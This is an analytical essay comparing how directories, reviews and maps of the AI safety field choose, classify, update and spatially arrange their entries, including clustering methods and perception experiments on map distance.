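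The team drafted categories for sorting the links, based on the previous year's list, its own expertise and the first papers it had collected. Members then divided about 70 agendas among themselves, splitting some and merging others as they went. They asked ten friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, and then asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best. In the acknowledgments, the team thanked 34 people by name, including Krakovna, who had also given Mallah feedback on his 2017 tree.

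Specialists are well placed to notice errors in descriptions of their own agenda, but they are less likely to notice that an agenda from another part of the field is missing.

### A tree with repeats

The team writes that it "settled for" a tree, which suggests a compromise. A tree works as a table of contents and gives each agenda one place for its description. Like Mallah, the team lists work more than once when it belongs in more than one place. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper on using consistency training to stop flattery and jailbreaks under Google DeepMind and again under methods that adjust a model after its main training.

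The first edition was stricter. Gavin, who gives only his first name, wrote in 2023 that it mapped work to conceptual clusters "1-1", but he listed activation engineering twice. This technique steers a model's output by changing the numbers inside the model while it runs. It appears once as a way to understand models, with an estimate of about 15 full-time workers, and again as a way to control them, with an estimate of about 20. Alex Turner and Andy Zou are listed in both entries, so adding the estimates would count some people twice.

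Each edition also has "See also" links between related agendas, like the orange lines on Mallah's tree. On the website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) groups agendas from different branches under 13 problems from a list by a researcher known as davidad. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that a system's goals may generalize wrongly outside its training, and 26 address the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors.

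The review lists no agendas for one problem, which is that any plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to verify. This doesn't show that nobody is working on it, because the team explained in the 2024 edition that the problem was largely outside the review's scope. The other counts are uncertain too, because the team guessed which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded.

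### One agenda page

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for example, a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, opens with a one-sentence summary of the agenda. Researchers working on this agenda use lightweight tools to look inside a model and fix a particular safety problem, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model.

A theory of change follows the summary and briefly explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk. In this case, researchers would quickly build monitoring and control tools that help with real problems, such as detecting a model's hidden goals. The page then lists the general approach ("cognitive"), ten people, an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time workers, and three outputs with their authors.

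Only three of the ten people, Been Kim, Neel Nanda and Sam Marks, helped write any of the three outputs. The others include David Chalmers, a philosopher, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The page doesn't explain why they are there or how the team arrived at 30 to 60 workers. Readers with questions about the outputs would do better to start with the people who wrote them.

The forum post's entry on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or behavior from a trained model) also lists funders, a published critique and three related parts of the tree. It gives the agenda's "target case" as pessimistic, which roughly means the work should still help if alignment turns out to be hard.

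### Inactive agendas

The team moved agendas with no public output during the year to a list near the bottom, and put only those it knew to be inactive in the graveyard. For most of them, it first asked the people involved whether it had missed anything.

It can be hard to tell whether an agenda is dead. In 2023 OpenAI had a team called Superalignment, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. After the review's 2024 edition came out, a reader objected to the Superalignment entry because the team had dissolved and its leaders had left. One of the compilers replied that related work continued in another OpenAI team and elsewhere in the field, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still very much alive. Because the review lists agendas rather than organizations, the end of the team was not enough to put the entry in the graveyard.

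### From purpose to access

The 2023 and 2024 editions separated work on understanding existing models from work on controlling them. In 2025 the team replaced this with a split between black-box and white-box safety. Black-box researchers work with a model's training, inputs and outputs, and white-box researchers examine what happens inside it. The tree's other main sections include theory, evaluations and work on groups of interacting AI systems.

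The old split was based on what researchers wanted to achieve, but one kind of work can have both aims. In a note to the 2024 edition, the team admitted that much interpretability research is meant to help control or align models. The new split is based on how much of the model researchers look at, which is usually easier to tell from a paper.

| Work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety |
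| Activation engineering | Understand existing models; Control the thing | Control the thing | White-box safety |
| Control evaluations | Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| Capability evaluations | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | Evals |
| Corrigibility | Theory | Theory | Theory |

The compilers changed their categories between editions, so a reader comparing them might think that activation engineering had changed its aims twice. The team warns that the 2025 categories are specific to that year and will need adapting.

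The new boundary between black-box and white-box safety also has awkward cases. The team files unlearning under black-box safety but describes it as a mixture of both approaches. Of the 18 outputs listed for unlearning, the team classes eight as mostly white-box and five as mostly black-box. Black-box safety also contains an agenda on steering models at runtime, although that agenda includes changing a model's internal representations. Activation engineering, which does much the same thing, is under white-box safety. A "See also" link joins the two agendas, but a reader who ignores it could easily miss one of them.

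### How omissions get corrected

One researcher noticed that the 2024 edition left out his agenda, which the 2023 edition had listed under "Social-instinct AGI." He studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, and whether an AI could have something similar. He commented that the omission was fine, since nobody can cover everything, and linked to an update on his work. A compiler then added the section back under "Control the thing," where it had been the year before. The 2025 edition has an entry called "Brainlike-AGI Safety" with a very similar description, so the agenda appears to have been kept when the categories changed.

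The correction was easy because he knew the review, read the new edition and had an earlier entry to point to. A university researcher who has never heard of LessWrong has none of these advantages. The team rightly says that leaving out a paper or person "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance," and this applies especially to academic work.

Comments can correct descriptions as well as omissions. The head of a small theory group told the compilers that the group had a new name and had averaged two full-time workers in 2024, when the compilers had estimated one to ten. The researcher also said they were definitely wrong to rate the group's target case as the worst case.

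In 2025, a commenter from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, reported a more worrying error. The review gave invented titles to three of the company's outputs, although the links were correct. It also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a web address that looked like a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up, and didn't know how many other sections had the same problem. The team says that it wrote the review itself and closely checked the work of language models, which it used to extract details from papers and for final formatting. Either task could have introduced the invented titles.

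### How a computed map works

Hand sorting depends on what the compilers think the categories should be, while a computed map starts from similarities between the texts. Building a computed map usually takes four steps.

The software first turns each text, often just the title and abstract, into a vector, a list of numbers. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on bias in AI, used three language models that produce lists of 384 or 768 numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but texts about similar things tend to get similar lists.

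The software then finds each text's nearest neighbors. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions matter. Suppose an article on switching off robots has the vector (3, 4, 0), one on corrigible agents has (4, 3, 0), and one on AI treaties has (0, 0, 5). Each vector has a length of 5. The first two articles have a similarity of (12 + 12 + 0) / 25, or 0.96, while the treaty article has a similarity of 0 to both. The robot article's nearest neighbor is therefore the one on corrigible agents, even if the two share few words.

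Another algorithm reduces the 384 dimensions to two so that the texts can be plotted as dots on a page. It is designed to keep neighboring texts close together.

Finally, the software divides the texts into groups. In one method, k-means, someone first chooses the number of groups. The software starts with that many center points, assigns each text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A person then usually reads some of the texts in each group and names it. The names, and often the number of groups, therefore come from people, even though the map may look entirely automatic.

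### Five clusters in 2022

Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, applied these steps to the alignment literature. They started with a bibliography from early 2020 and very conservatively added articles from other lists and their own knowledge, to limit the number of irrelevant ones. Their analysis used the two largest sources, the AI Alignment Forum and arXiv.

They made the vectors with SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, flattened them with the UMAP algorithm, and then used k-means to sort the articles into five groups. They chose five by plotting how far articles were from their group's center for different numbers of groups and looking for the "elbow," the point where adding another group stops reducing that distance much. They skimmed articles in each group, looked at its most prolific authors, and suggested these descriptions.

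| Cluster | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| Alignment foundations | Formal concepts and theory for present and future research |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical aspects of the transition to advanced AI |
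| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and stopping systems from acting against them |

Most researchers published more in some clusters than in others. Stuart Armstrong, who had posted one of the early lists of organizations Turchin knew of, was the exception and published heavily in all five.

The foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work. It depended more than any other cluster on a few prolific writers, and most of it appeared on the Alignment Forum. The map showed it apart from agent alignment and tool alignment, which was consistent with an existing complaint that theorists had little contact with people doing applied work.

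Part of the theorists' apparent isolation came from missing papers. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that publications on arXiv seemed to be falling, which was surprising in a growing field, and suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish alignment articles from the articles they cite, and ran it on arXiv's AI section. After they added the papers that scored above 75 percent, the decline became a rapid increase. The five clusters stayed in distinct regions, but the new papers filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment.

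They called their approach comparatively unbiased and offered it as a baseline for judging hand-made maps, including the Future of Life Institute's. The claim is reasonable if it means less biased rather than free of bias. They acknowledged that papers and forum posts have different formats, which affects the vectors, and that researchers may never publish on some important topics because the information is dangerous. Counting articles also favors questions that are easy to write about.

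Later writers were less careful with the clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) credits the team with discovering five clusters in the alignment literature and uses them to organize its own examples. But k-means would have produced four clusters or nine if the team had chosen that number. The elbow is some evidence that five was a good choice for those articles in 2022, but much weaker evidence that the field still has five parts.

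The team considered the collection of articles its main product. A developer wrote in *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) about joining a new group, Alignment Ecosystem Development, to make the collection searchable. A search tool can use the vectors directly to find similar articles, avoiding the errors that flattening them introduces.

### What flattening distorts

Some distortion is unavoidable. In three dimensions, four points can all be equally far apart, like the corners of a pyramid with triangular faces, but on a page they can't. The best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41 percent longer than its sides. In 384 dimensions, 385 points can be equally far apart, but on a page the farthest pair must be at least 18 times as far apart as the closest pair. This is an extreme case, because real papers aren't all equally different from one another, but it shows how much distortion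 a flat map may require.

The usual algorithms deal with this by giving priority to near neighbors. t-SNE converts the distances between texts into probabilities that fall quickly as distance grows, so a text's placement depends mostly on its close neighbors and hardly at all on distant texts. It then moves the dots until the probabilities calculated from their positions match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each text to a chosen number of nearest neighbors, then pulls linked dots together and pushes others apart.

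Both show fairly well which texts are close neighbors, though they get some wrong. They show the distances between groups much less reliably. A group twice as far away on the page may not be twice as different, and a tight clump may contain texts that vary as much as those in a loose one. The horizontal and vertical directions have no meaning of their own, unlike the axes of a chart.

UMAP's settings also affect the map. Using few neighbors brings out fine detail but may break one subject into several islands, while using many shows more of the overall shape but loses small groups. Kirchner's team used 250 neighbors. *Whose fairness?* tried five values between 5 and 50, each with four settings for how tightly dots may pack together, for a total of 20 combinations for each of its three language models. For each model, the researchers kept the combination with the best silhouette score, which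 is high when items are close to their own group and far from the others.

This kind of tuning favors settings that make groups look distinct. For two of the three models, the best setting let dots pack as tightly as possible. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with UMAP's default settings to check that the grouping came from the papers and not the tuning. Anyone who publishes a computed map should probably do the same, because readers can't tell how many other versions the makers rejected.

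### Computed maps since 2025

The largest recent map to include AI safety comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Each dot is a cluster of publications, and a filter shows the clusters where at least 10 percent of the articles from the past five years concern AI safety. Users can raise this threshold, but at 10 percent, most of a cluster's recent articles may be about other topics. ETO wrote its own definition of AI safety research because, as it points out, no authoritative one exists.

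ETO is unusually clear about what the positions on its map mean. An exact position for each cluster would take thousands of dimensions, so the two coordinates are approximations. The layout algorithm is partly random and gives a different result each time, so ETO runs it several times and uses the layout that differs least from the others. This avoids outliers but can't remove errors that all the layouts share.

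ETO used to form its clusters from citations alone, and some combined very different subjects because one article happened to cite another. In December 2025 it began to require similar titles and abstracts as well, as *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains. The new clusters don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so readers can't simply look up the citation-based clusters from CSET's brief on three areas of AI safety to see how they have grown.

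The new clusters can still show which research topics are growing now. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* highlights one cluster, "Security and Safety of Language Models," which ranks among the 50 fastest-growing on the map by growth rating.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) contains a network of terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of AI safety papers. This kind of map is useful for learning a field's vocabulary, but it doesn't show which papers belong to the same agenda.

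For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics. To explore the papers, they used vectors to group them by topic and drew networks of terms. They then developed categories by hand over three rounds, ending with 56 kinds of risk and 70 kinds of remedy for AI safety. One of them assigned the papers to categories after reading their titles and abstracts.

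They also charted papers by how much each one engages with the other field and how far it integrates ideas from both. A language model scored the papers from 1 to 4 on each axis, and 95.4 percent landed in the region for papers that don't really engage with the other field. About 31 percent of the papers that bridged the two fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones.

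A high position on this chart has a clear meaning, unlike one in a UMAP picture, but the scores are uncertain. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons justified, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of these changes may have corrected real mistakes, but the later figures aren't an independent check.

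### The trial that Arb Research rejected

Arb Research's team also tried automatic clustering for the 2025 review, asking an AI model to revise their categories from the bottom up to fit the papers they had collected. They reported that it "wasn't very good." In their account of the method, they didn't publish the rejected categories or say what was wrong with them.

The verdict deserves some weight because the team had good reason to want the trial to work. They had hundreds of links to sort, and they expect the list to become too long to sort by hand at this level of detail, even with help from language models. But they were comparing the result with their own categories, so they may have marked down some groupings for being unfamiliar.

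The trial provides little evidence about the method Kirchner's team used. Arb Research's team mentions specialized vectors, clustering and t-SNE as more advanced options it is still looking at, so it apparently hadn't tested them properly. A fairer test would be to show researchers two unlabeled groupings of the same papers, one computed and one made by hand, and ask which groups their own work with more closely related papers. Arb's team has already published its code and its 3,300 candidate links, so somebody else could run this test with fairly little effort.

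## How the rules for choosing and updating entries compare

Arb Research's review, AI Watch and the map at aisafety.world all cover AI safety, but their purposes differ, so an organization can correctly appear in one and not the others. Rice wanted AI Watch to track who is involved in the field. The map is meant to show visitors what is active, and Arb's team wanted to know what researchers had published that year.

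### Five candidates

These five candidates are invented, and the verdicts depend on the details:

- A company trains large AI models, hopes to build AGI and has never mentioned safety.
- A new course on extinction risk from AI, run by people nobody in the field has heard of, takes its first students next month.
- A researcher with no employer has posted three original essays on alignment this year.
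- A blog about alignment is still online, but its last post is from 2023.
- A fund has given grants to reduce extinction risk from AI for five years and still does.

| Candidate | AI Watch | aisafety.world | Shallow Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Probably in | Out | Out, unless it publishes safety research |
| New course | In | Out | Out |
| Independent researcher | In | Unclear | In, as part of an agenda |
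| Dormant blog | Probably in | Out | Out |
| Funder | Out | In | No entry, but may appear inside one |

None of the five gets the same verdict everywhere.

Under AI Watch's rules, an organization should have stated an interest in AI safety, or someone with such an interest should have claimed that its work is relevant. The company has stated no such interest, and perhaps nobody has made that claim about its work. But Rice adds everyone at an AGI company if he can't identify its safety staff. Taken literally, this rule would list only ten people from a company with ten known safety researchers but the whole staff of a company with none, which Rice can't have intended.

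aisafety.world excludes a company that doesn't aim to reduce existential risk. Arb's team doesn't consider a company's aims, so it could list a good paper by the same company's engineers on detecting deception in models. The team's 2025 edition has a section for the work of AI labs.

The new course gets onto AI Watch because Rice hopes for output but doesn't require it. To get onto aisafety.world, a program needs at least one output or, if it is new, founders with a good record, and the course has neither. Arb's team sorts research, so the course wouldn't get an entry even after its students had graduated, though their papers could appear under the subjects they worked on.

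Where the researcher's essays appeared matters a lot. Arb's team would see essays on the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, but it mostly ignores private Google Docs and Discord chats. In *Methodology*, the team says it tries to include early work that is hard to pin down but admits it mostly ends up with "legible work on legible problems." It has also made its agendas "less charisma-based" than in 2024, so the researcher would more likely appear under a type of solution than under their own heading. Rice would accept the essays if they were original. The makers of aisafety.world hadn't settled how notable an independent person has to be to be listed.

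The dormant blog probably gets onto AI Watch as a product, Rice's word for things like tools and websites. He adds any product he can think of that is "somewhat usable, useful, and polished," regardless of when it was last updated. The blog doesn't qualify for aisafety.world, which requires entries to be active. Arb's review covers a single year, during which the blog published nothing.

Of the candidates, AI Watch excludes only the funder, because Rice leaves funders to Naik's donations site. *AI Safety World* gives papers, media and infrastructure as examples of output, but not grants. The map included funders from the start, however, so its makers evidently counted grants as output. Arb's team names funders under some agendas, though it no longer collects public funding figures.

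This fund's absence from AI Watch therefore doesn't mean that Rice has never heard of it. Likewise, if two of these sources have different numbers of entries, that doesn't mean the compilers of the shorter one know less about the field.

### The map and its older rule

The map at AISafety.com replaced the one at aisafety.world. Its team hasn't published a new rule, so the old map's rule is the obvious standard to check it against. In March 2026, the new map was inconsistent with that rule in at least two ways.

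It had cards for xAI and DeepSeek. xAI's card gives the company's mission as advancing people's understanding of the universe, and DeepSeek's describes a Chinese lab that develops and releases language models. Neither card mentions safety. The other seven cards that list capabilities research first, including those for OpenAI and Anthropic, also list empirical or conceptual research. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has warned about AI for years, which could be a reason to include the company, but its card doesn't give that reason.

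Three of the 20 cards in the map's blog category also described their blogs as inactive. Paul Christiano's is "no longer active", Cold Takes last had a post in 2024, and Victoria Krakovna's last post on AI was in 2023. Under the old rule, all three should have been removed, and the new map has a graveyard they could be moved to.

The best argument for listing xAI and DeepSeek is that a map of AI safety also needs to show what surrounds the field. A newcomer who finds PauseAI on the map will understand it better if she can also find the companies it wants governments to restrain. The team clearly intended this, because *Map of AI Safety v2* names capabilities research as one of the 16 categories. Rice defends AI Watch in a similar way, but his defense wouldn't cover DeepSeek as its card describes it, because he takes a listing to mean that whoever is listed claims to be working on safety.

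I think this defense justifies including companies like these on the map, but it doesn't explain which ones to include. In March the map had no card for Meta or Alibaba, which also train large models. Both should be there if the rule is to include the main companies building advanced AI, and DeepSeek shouldn't be if the rule is to include only those trying to reduce existential risk.

This matters more because the draft homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, describes the site's lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI." A visitor who reads that and then finds DeepSeek on the map could easily mistake it for a safety group.

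Keeping inactive blogs listed is easier to defend, because a good essay from 2019 is still worth reading, while a closed fund is useless to an applicant. Moving Christiano's blog to the graveyard would suggest that nobody needs to read it. Rice's test for products, whether they are still usable and useful, suits blogs better than a test of activity, which matters most for things that people apply to or join.

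### How much goes out of date between checks

Even a well-chosen entry can be wrong a month later. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many entries have changed since somebody last checked them. Suppose each entry changes at random, r times a year on average, and the team sweeps the whole list every T years. On an average day, the share of entries that have changed since the last sweep is:

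share changed = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The probability that an entry has changed since someone checked it t years ago is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The formula averages this probability over the interval between sweeps, as t rises from zero to T. When rT is small, the result is close to rT/2, because the last sweep was, on average, half an interval ago.

The rates in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

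| Kind of entry | Changes per year | Time between sweeps | Average share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0.24 | Three months | 3% |
| Organization | 0.24 | One year | 11% |
| Funder's open or closed status | 4 | Three months | 37% |
| Funder's open or closed status | 4 | Two weeks | 7% |

Three percent of the 312 cards on AISafety.com's map would be about nine. Checking the whole map every two weeks would reduce that to one or two, which hardly seems worth the work. The two-week check makes a big difference for the list of funders, so the team is right to treat the two lists differently.

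The formula overstates how often funders' statuses are wrong, because a fund can close and reopen between sweeps, which makes the directory's "open" correct again. Allowing for this lowers the share of wrong statuses from 37 to about 28 percent under quarterly sweeps, but leaves it at about 7 percent under two-week sweeps. Many closing dates are also public in advance, so the team can plan for them.

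There is a little evidence on how often the map changes. Between the versions dated March 7 and March 25, 2026, the team changed at least seven of the map's 300 or so cards. It corrected or updated two names and revised the listed length of a startup program and the listed title of a BlueDot course. It also rewrote and recategorized two other cards, renaming one, and removed the card for a French policy lab.

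Seven changes in 18 days works out to about 0.45 per card per year, nearly twice the rate in the illustration. At that rate, with quarterly sweeps, about 5 or 6 percent of cards would be out of date on an average day. This estimate is very rough, because the team may have been catching up on old mistakes and the count leaves out changes that nobody noticed. Most of the seven changes were also small. A visitor loses little if a card gives the wrong length for a program, but could waste an afternoon applying to one that has closed.

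AI Watch has no published schedule of sweeps. At the illustrative rate of 0.24, an entry that nobody has checked for two years has a 38 percent chance of having changed. Arb's review, by contrast, comes out as a dated yearly edition. An entry on what researchers published up to November 2025 will still be correct in 2030, although a reader who wants to know what they are doing then will need a newer source.

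### What two directories both miss

Checking a directory's existing entries doesn't reveal the organizations it has never listed. Comparing two directories can give an estimate of how many are missing, through a method that ecologists use to count animals.

Suppose one directory lists 200 organizations, another lists 150, and 100 appear in both. The larger directory then includes two-thirds of the smaller one's entries. If it also includes two-thirds of the whole field, the field has 200 ÷ (2/3) = 300 organizations. Together, the directories list 250 different organizations, so about 50 are in neither.

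This works only if being in one directory doesn't make an organization more likely to be in the other. Copying breaks that condition. Suppose the compiler of the smaller directory copies 30 organizations from the larger one that she hadn't found herself. She now has 180, with 130 in common, and the estimate falls to 200 × 180 ÷ 130, or about 277. The estimated number missing from both directories drops from 50 to 27, even though the field hasn't shrunk and nobody has discovered any new organizations.

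Compilers in AI safety know one another's work. In *Methodology*, Arb's team lists AISafety.com's organization cards among related efforts, and AISafety.com's map has a card for AI Watch. Checking other directories is a sensible way to find entries and benefits readers, but it makes the estimate too low. Differences in fame have a similar effect even without copying, because every compiler finds OpenAI but few find a three-person group in Jakarta.

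Different inclusion rules shift the estimate the other way. AI Watch has 155 organizations and AISafety.com's map has 312 cards, but many of the cards are for blogs, courses and videos that Rice wouldn't count as organizations. In a small sample, the ten organizations that AI Watch links to Paul Christiano, seven have a card on the map. One of the seven, Open Philanthropy, is listed under its new name, Coefficient Giving, so software that compared names would miss it.

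The three without cards are the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024; UC Berkeley; and Theiss Research, a general science nonprofit. None of these omissions looks like an oversight, so putting seven out of ten into the formula would give a meaningless estimate of about 446 entries for the field. A proper estimate would need two lists of active organizations, with the same rule for choosing entries and matched names, from compilers who hadn't copied from each other.

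A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* said its count was missing three organizations: Good Ancestors, the Centre for Future Generations and Pour Demain. In March 2026, AISafety.com's map had cards for the first two but not for Pour Demain, though the map's team may have had a reason to leave it out.

### Directories about directories

Some directories also list other directories, and these entries are easy to check because the listed directories' makers have published the facts. The Failure First website has two entries about AISafety.com, and both contain mistakes.

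*AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)* says the map began in 2022, but *Map of AI Safety v2*, written by the map's own team, says the original came out in 2023. Elverlin bought the domain in 2017 and the second version dates from 2025, so 2022 doesn't match any of these events. The entry also lists the funding as unknown, although the first map's announcement credits Nonlinear's bounty and the draft of *About us* names the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The compiler may not have seen the draft, but the announcement had been public for years.

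The other entry, *Volunteer Projects Directory (AISafety.com)*, describes the site's page of volunteer projects as a directory for mapping research teams and gaps. The page, *Volunteer projects*, actually lists many kinds of projects seeking volunteers, including one to create off-grid shared houses that could withstand global catastrophes. A directory of research teams is just one of the projects listed, and the entry seems to mistakenly apply that project's description to the whole page.

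Both entries have a "last verified" date of March 22, 2026. The one with the wrong founding year is also rated "high" for confidence in its data. A recent date is only useful if readers know what the check involved. Someone who confirms that a link works can honestly record a check without looking at the founding year.

The same entries explain why something is listed better than AISafety.com does. They state that the map is included to help track coverage, not because it does safety research, and that a stricter list of organizations might leave out the volunteer page. A similar note on the cards for xAI and DeepSeek would solve most of the problem with them.

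Makers' own pages can go out of date too. On the page explaining his rules, Rice describes how he chooses products for AI Watch, but further down says he might start tracking tools and websites one day. He also says a limit on his working hours will last "for several more weeks", but gives no date. It therefore helps to check the age of a first-hand page before using it to verify an entry.

### Who should do the updating

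Reader suggestions are the easiest way for maintainers to get corrections, and they can bring in organizations the maintainers have never heard of, but they work best for people who already know the directory. Maintainers can reduce this problem by looking for new entries and changes themselves. When a forum post announced Trajectory Labs, an AI safety office in Toronto, Robertson replied that he had added it to the map. He did the same for a new policy course, and he updated the status of a career advising service when it relaunched.

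All three were openings or relaunches. People like to announce these, but few founders write a post when they abandon a project. Suggestions and announcements will therefore tend to make a directory grow, and somebody has to look deliberately for entries to remove.

Paid staff can do that if the list is short enough. At an assumed ten minutes per card, four sweeps a year of 312 cards take 208 hours, or about five working weeks. AISafety.com's 1.25 paid staff can cover that, even with its other lists to maintain. Rice's database, AI Watch, lists 9,061 positions, and one sweep at the same speed would take about 1,510 hours, or 38 working weeks. Quarterly sweeps would need roughly three full-time people. AI Watch has had paid updates for years and still has thousands of blank end dates, as one would expect for a list of that size.

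Arb's team spends about two hours on each of its 70 or so agendas, or about 140 hours per edition, not counting the search for papers. That is less time than the map's sweeps would take, and it produces summaries and critiques as well as corrections. However, a mistake may stay in the review for a year unless a commenter catches it.

Automatic updates work well for information that someone else already maintains in a structured form. AISafety.com automatically imports its job listings from 80,000 Hours, so its team doesn't need to check each job. Software is much less reliable at classifying texts by topic, as Arb's team found when its language model missed relevant papers.

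Software would be better used to flag entries for people to check. A program can easily record the date of a blog's latest post, or detect that an organization has changed its name on its homepage or that a fund's application form has disappeared. A person can then decide whether the blog is dormant or its author is on holiday. These checks would also help with the card that dates Krakovna's last AI post to 2023, which will be wrong as soon as she writes another.

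The people behind an entry could also update it themselves, as Brooks proposes for grantmaking.ai. They know the facts best, and they have a good reason to keep the profile current while they want a grant. They lose that reason once they get one or give up, so a directory that relies on them will still need someone to check the profiles that are no longer being updated.

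## What an entry's position on a map means

An entry can be well chosen and up to date and still mislead readers because of where the mapmaker placed it. Mira's map, for example, shows the Harbor Fund right next to Ellery Lab, though the fund gives the lab no money. How much this matters depends on whether people assume that things close together on a page are connected, which geographers have tested.

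### Do readers take nearness for similarity?

Nearby places tend to be alike, for example in rainfall or dialect. In *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations* (2003), Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues tested whether people also expect nearby points in non-geographic diagrams to be alike.

In their first experiment, 44 students looked at projected pictures of scattered black dots. The researchers told them that each dot was a document, such as a book or a news story, but didn't tell them how to judge which documents were similar. To avoid hinting at distance, the practice questions used pictures of a dog, a cat and a tiger. Three dots in each picture were labeled A, 1 and 2, and the students rated whether A was more similar to 1 or to 2. The scale used for the analysis ran from 1 (A is much more similar to dot 1) to 9 (A is much more similar to dot 2),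 with 5 meaning no difference.

In four of the ten pictures, one numbered dot was closer to A than the other, and raters on average judged the closer one more similar to A in all four. Across all ten pictures, the correlation between relative distance and rated similarity averaged 0.43, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The researchers varied the distances more systematically in a second experiment, with 48 other students. When the two numbered dots were equally far from A, the average rating was 4.9. It fell to 4.4 when dot 2 was one and a half times as far away as dot 1, to 3.7 at twice the distance and to 3.3 at two and a half times. Moving dot 2 to three times the distance had no further effect. The average correlation for these five pictures was 0.70.

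So the students used distance, but fairly cautiously. Even the most lopsided ratings averaged only 1.7 points from the middle of the scale, out of a possible 4. Eleven of the 48 students didn't show the expected pattern, including two who rated all five pictures as equal. The dots also had no names or descriptions, so the students had nothing else to base their ratings on.

Grouping could override distance. In one picture, students rated A as more similar to dot 2, which was in the same cluster, than to dot 1, which was much closer (the average rating was 6.4). Rows of dots also affected the ratings. When dots 1 and 2 were equally far from A, students rated dot 1 as more similar to A if three or four dots lined up between A and dot 1. One or two dots made no difference.

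An entry's position can mislead readers of illustrated maps, because the artist may place entries wherever there is room. If the artist leaves a gap in the middle of the training area for a hill, the courses on either side may look like two different kinds of course. Five institutes drawn along a road may look like a series.

The size of the picture also mattered. In the second experiment, half the students saw an image that filled about 20 degrees of their view, and half saw one that filled about 37 degrees. The correlation between distance and similarity was 0.52 for the small image and 0.83 for the large one. A laptop screen 30 centimeters wide, seen from 60 centimeters away, fills about 28 degrees, and a phone held upright fills perhaps 13. Distances may therefore influence readers less on a phone, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the effect came from the image's physical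 size or from how much of the view it filled. Clusters and rows worked about equally well at both sizes.

Many maps of AI safety also have lines or borders. *The First Law of Cognitive Geography* (Fabrikant, Ruocco and colleagues, 2002) reports early results for displays with these features, apparently from the same 44 students. When lines connected the documents, students followed the lines and largely ignored straight-line distance. Membership in a drawn region also changed their judgments, but less. The border between the Harbor Fund and Ellery Lab should therefore make the two seem less connected, and a decorative footpath between them would probably make them seem more so.

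Readers probably treat a bordered region as a category and assume that its members have something in common, which would be correct on a map like AISafety.com's. The border probably doesn't work by making entries look farther apart. *Common Region and Spatial Performance Using Map-Like Displays* reports an experiment in which people judged the positions of cities on a display with invented countries. Borders made them faster at comparing two cities in the same country but didn't distort their estimates of distance.

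These results don't support a simple rule that near means similar. *The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008), which continued this research, concluded that the connection between distance and similarity is less obvious to viewers than designers commonly assume.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a map of AI safety. The effect could well be weaker, because entries have names and readers can click on them. Someone who already knows that OpenAI and PauseAI disagree won't decide otherwise because their logos are close together. A newcomer who recognizes none of the names is more like the students with their unlabeled dots, and newcomers are the main audience for these maps.

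### What a flat picture can't show

A mapmaker can't always make the distances between entries match how closely the entries are related. Four equally related research agendas, for example, can't all be the same distance apart on a page, and the same limit applies to papers on a computed map. If three of the agendas are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the fourth can go in the center, but it is then only 0.58 of a side from each of the others, so it looks like the hub of the group.

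A square is better, but two of the six pairs of agendas have to go on its longer diagonals, so they look less related than the others. There are three ways to choose those two pairs, and nothing about the agendas makes one choice better than another.

Mapmakers could give up on exact distances and only try to put related things next to each other, but this is hard too. Five branches around a center make ten pairs, and only five of those pairs can be neighbors.

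The Future of Life Institute's 2017 tree has five branches. If they go around the center in the same order as in the paper's table of contents, Validation is between Verification and Security, and isn't next to Foundations or Control. But most of the cross-links from Logical Uncertainty, which is in Foundations, lead to Validation, and the two entries for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are under Validation and Control. Mallah could have put Validation between Foundations and Control, but then it would no longer have been next to Verification, the subject readers most need to distinguish from it.

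Regions with borders can have more neighbors than branches in a ring, but there is still a limit. To find it, put a dot in each region and draw a line between two dots whenever their regions share a border. Each line can pass through the shared border, so no two lines need to cross. Mathematicians call such a drawing a planar graph, and Euler's formula applies to it if it is all in one piece:

dots − lines + faces = 2

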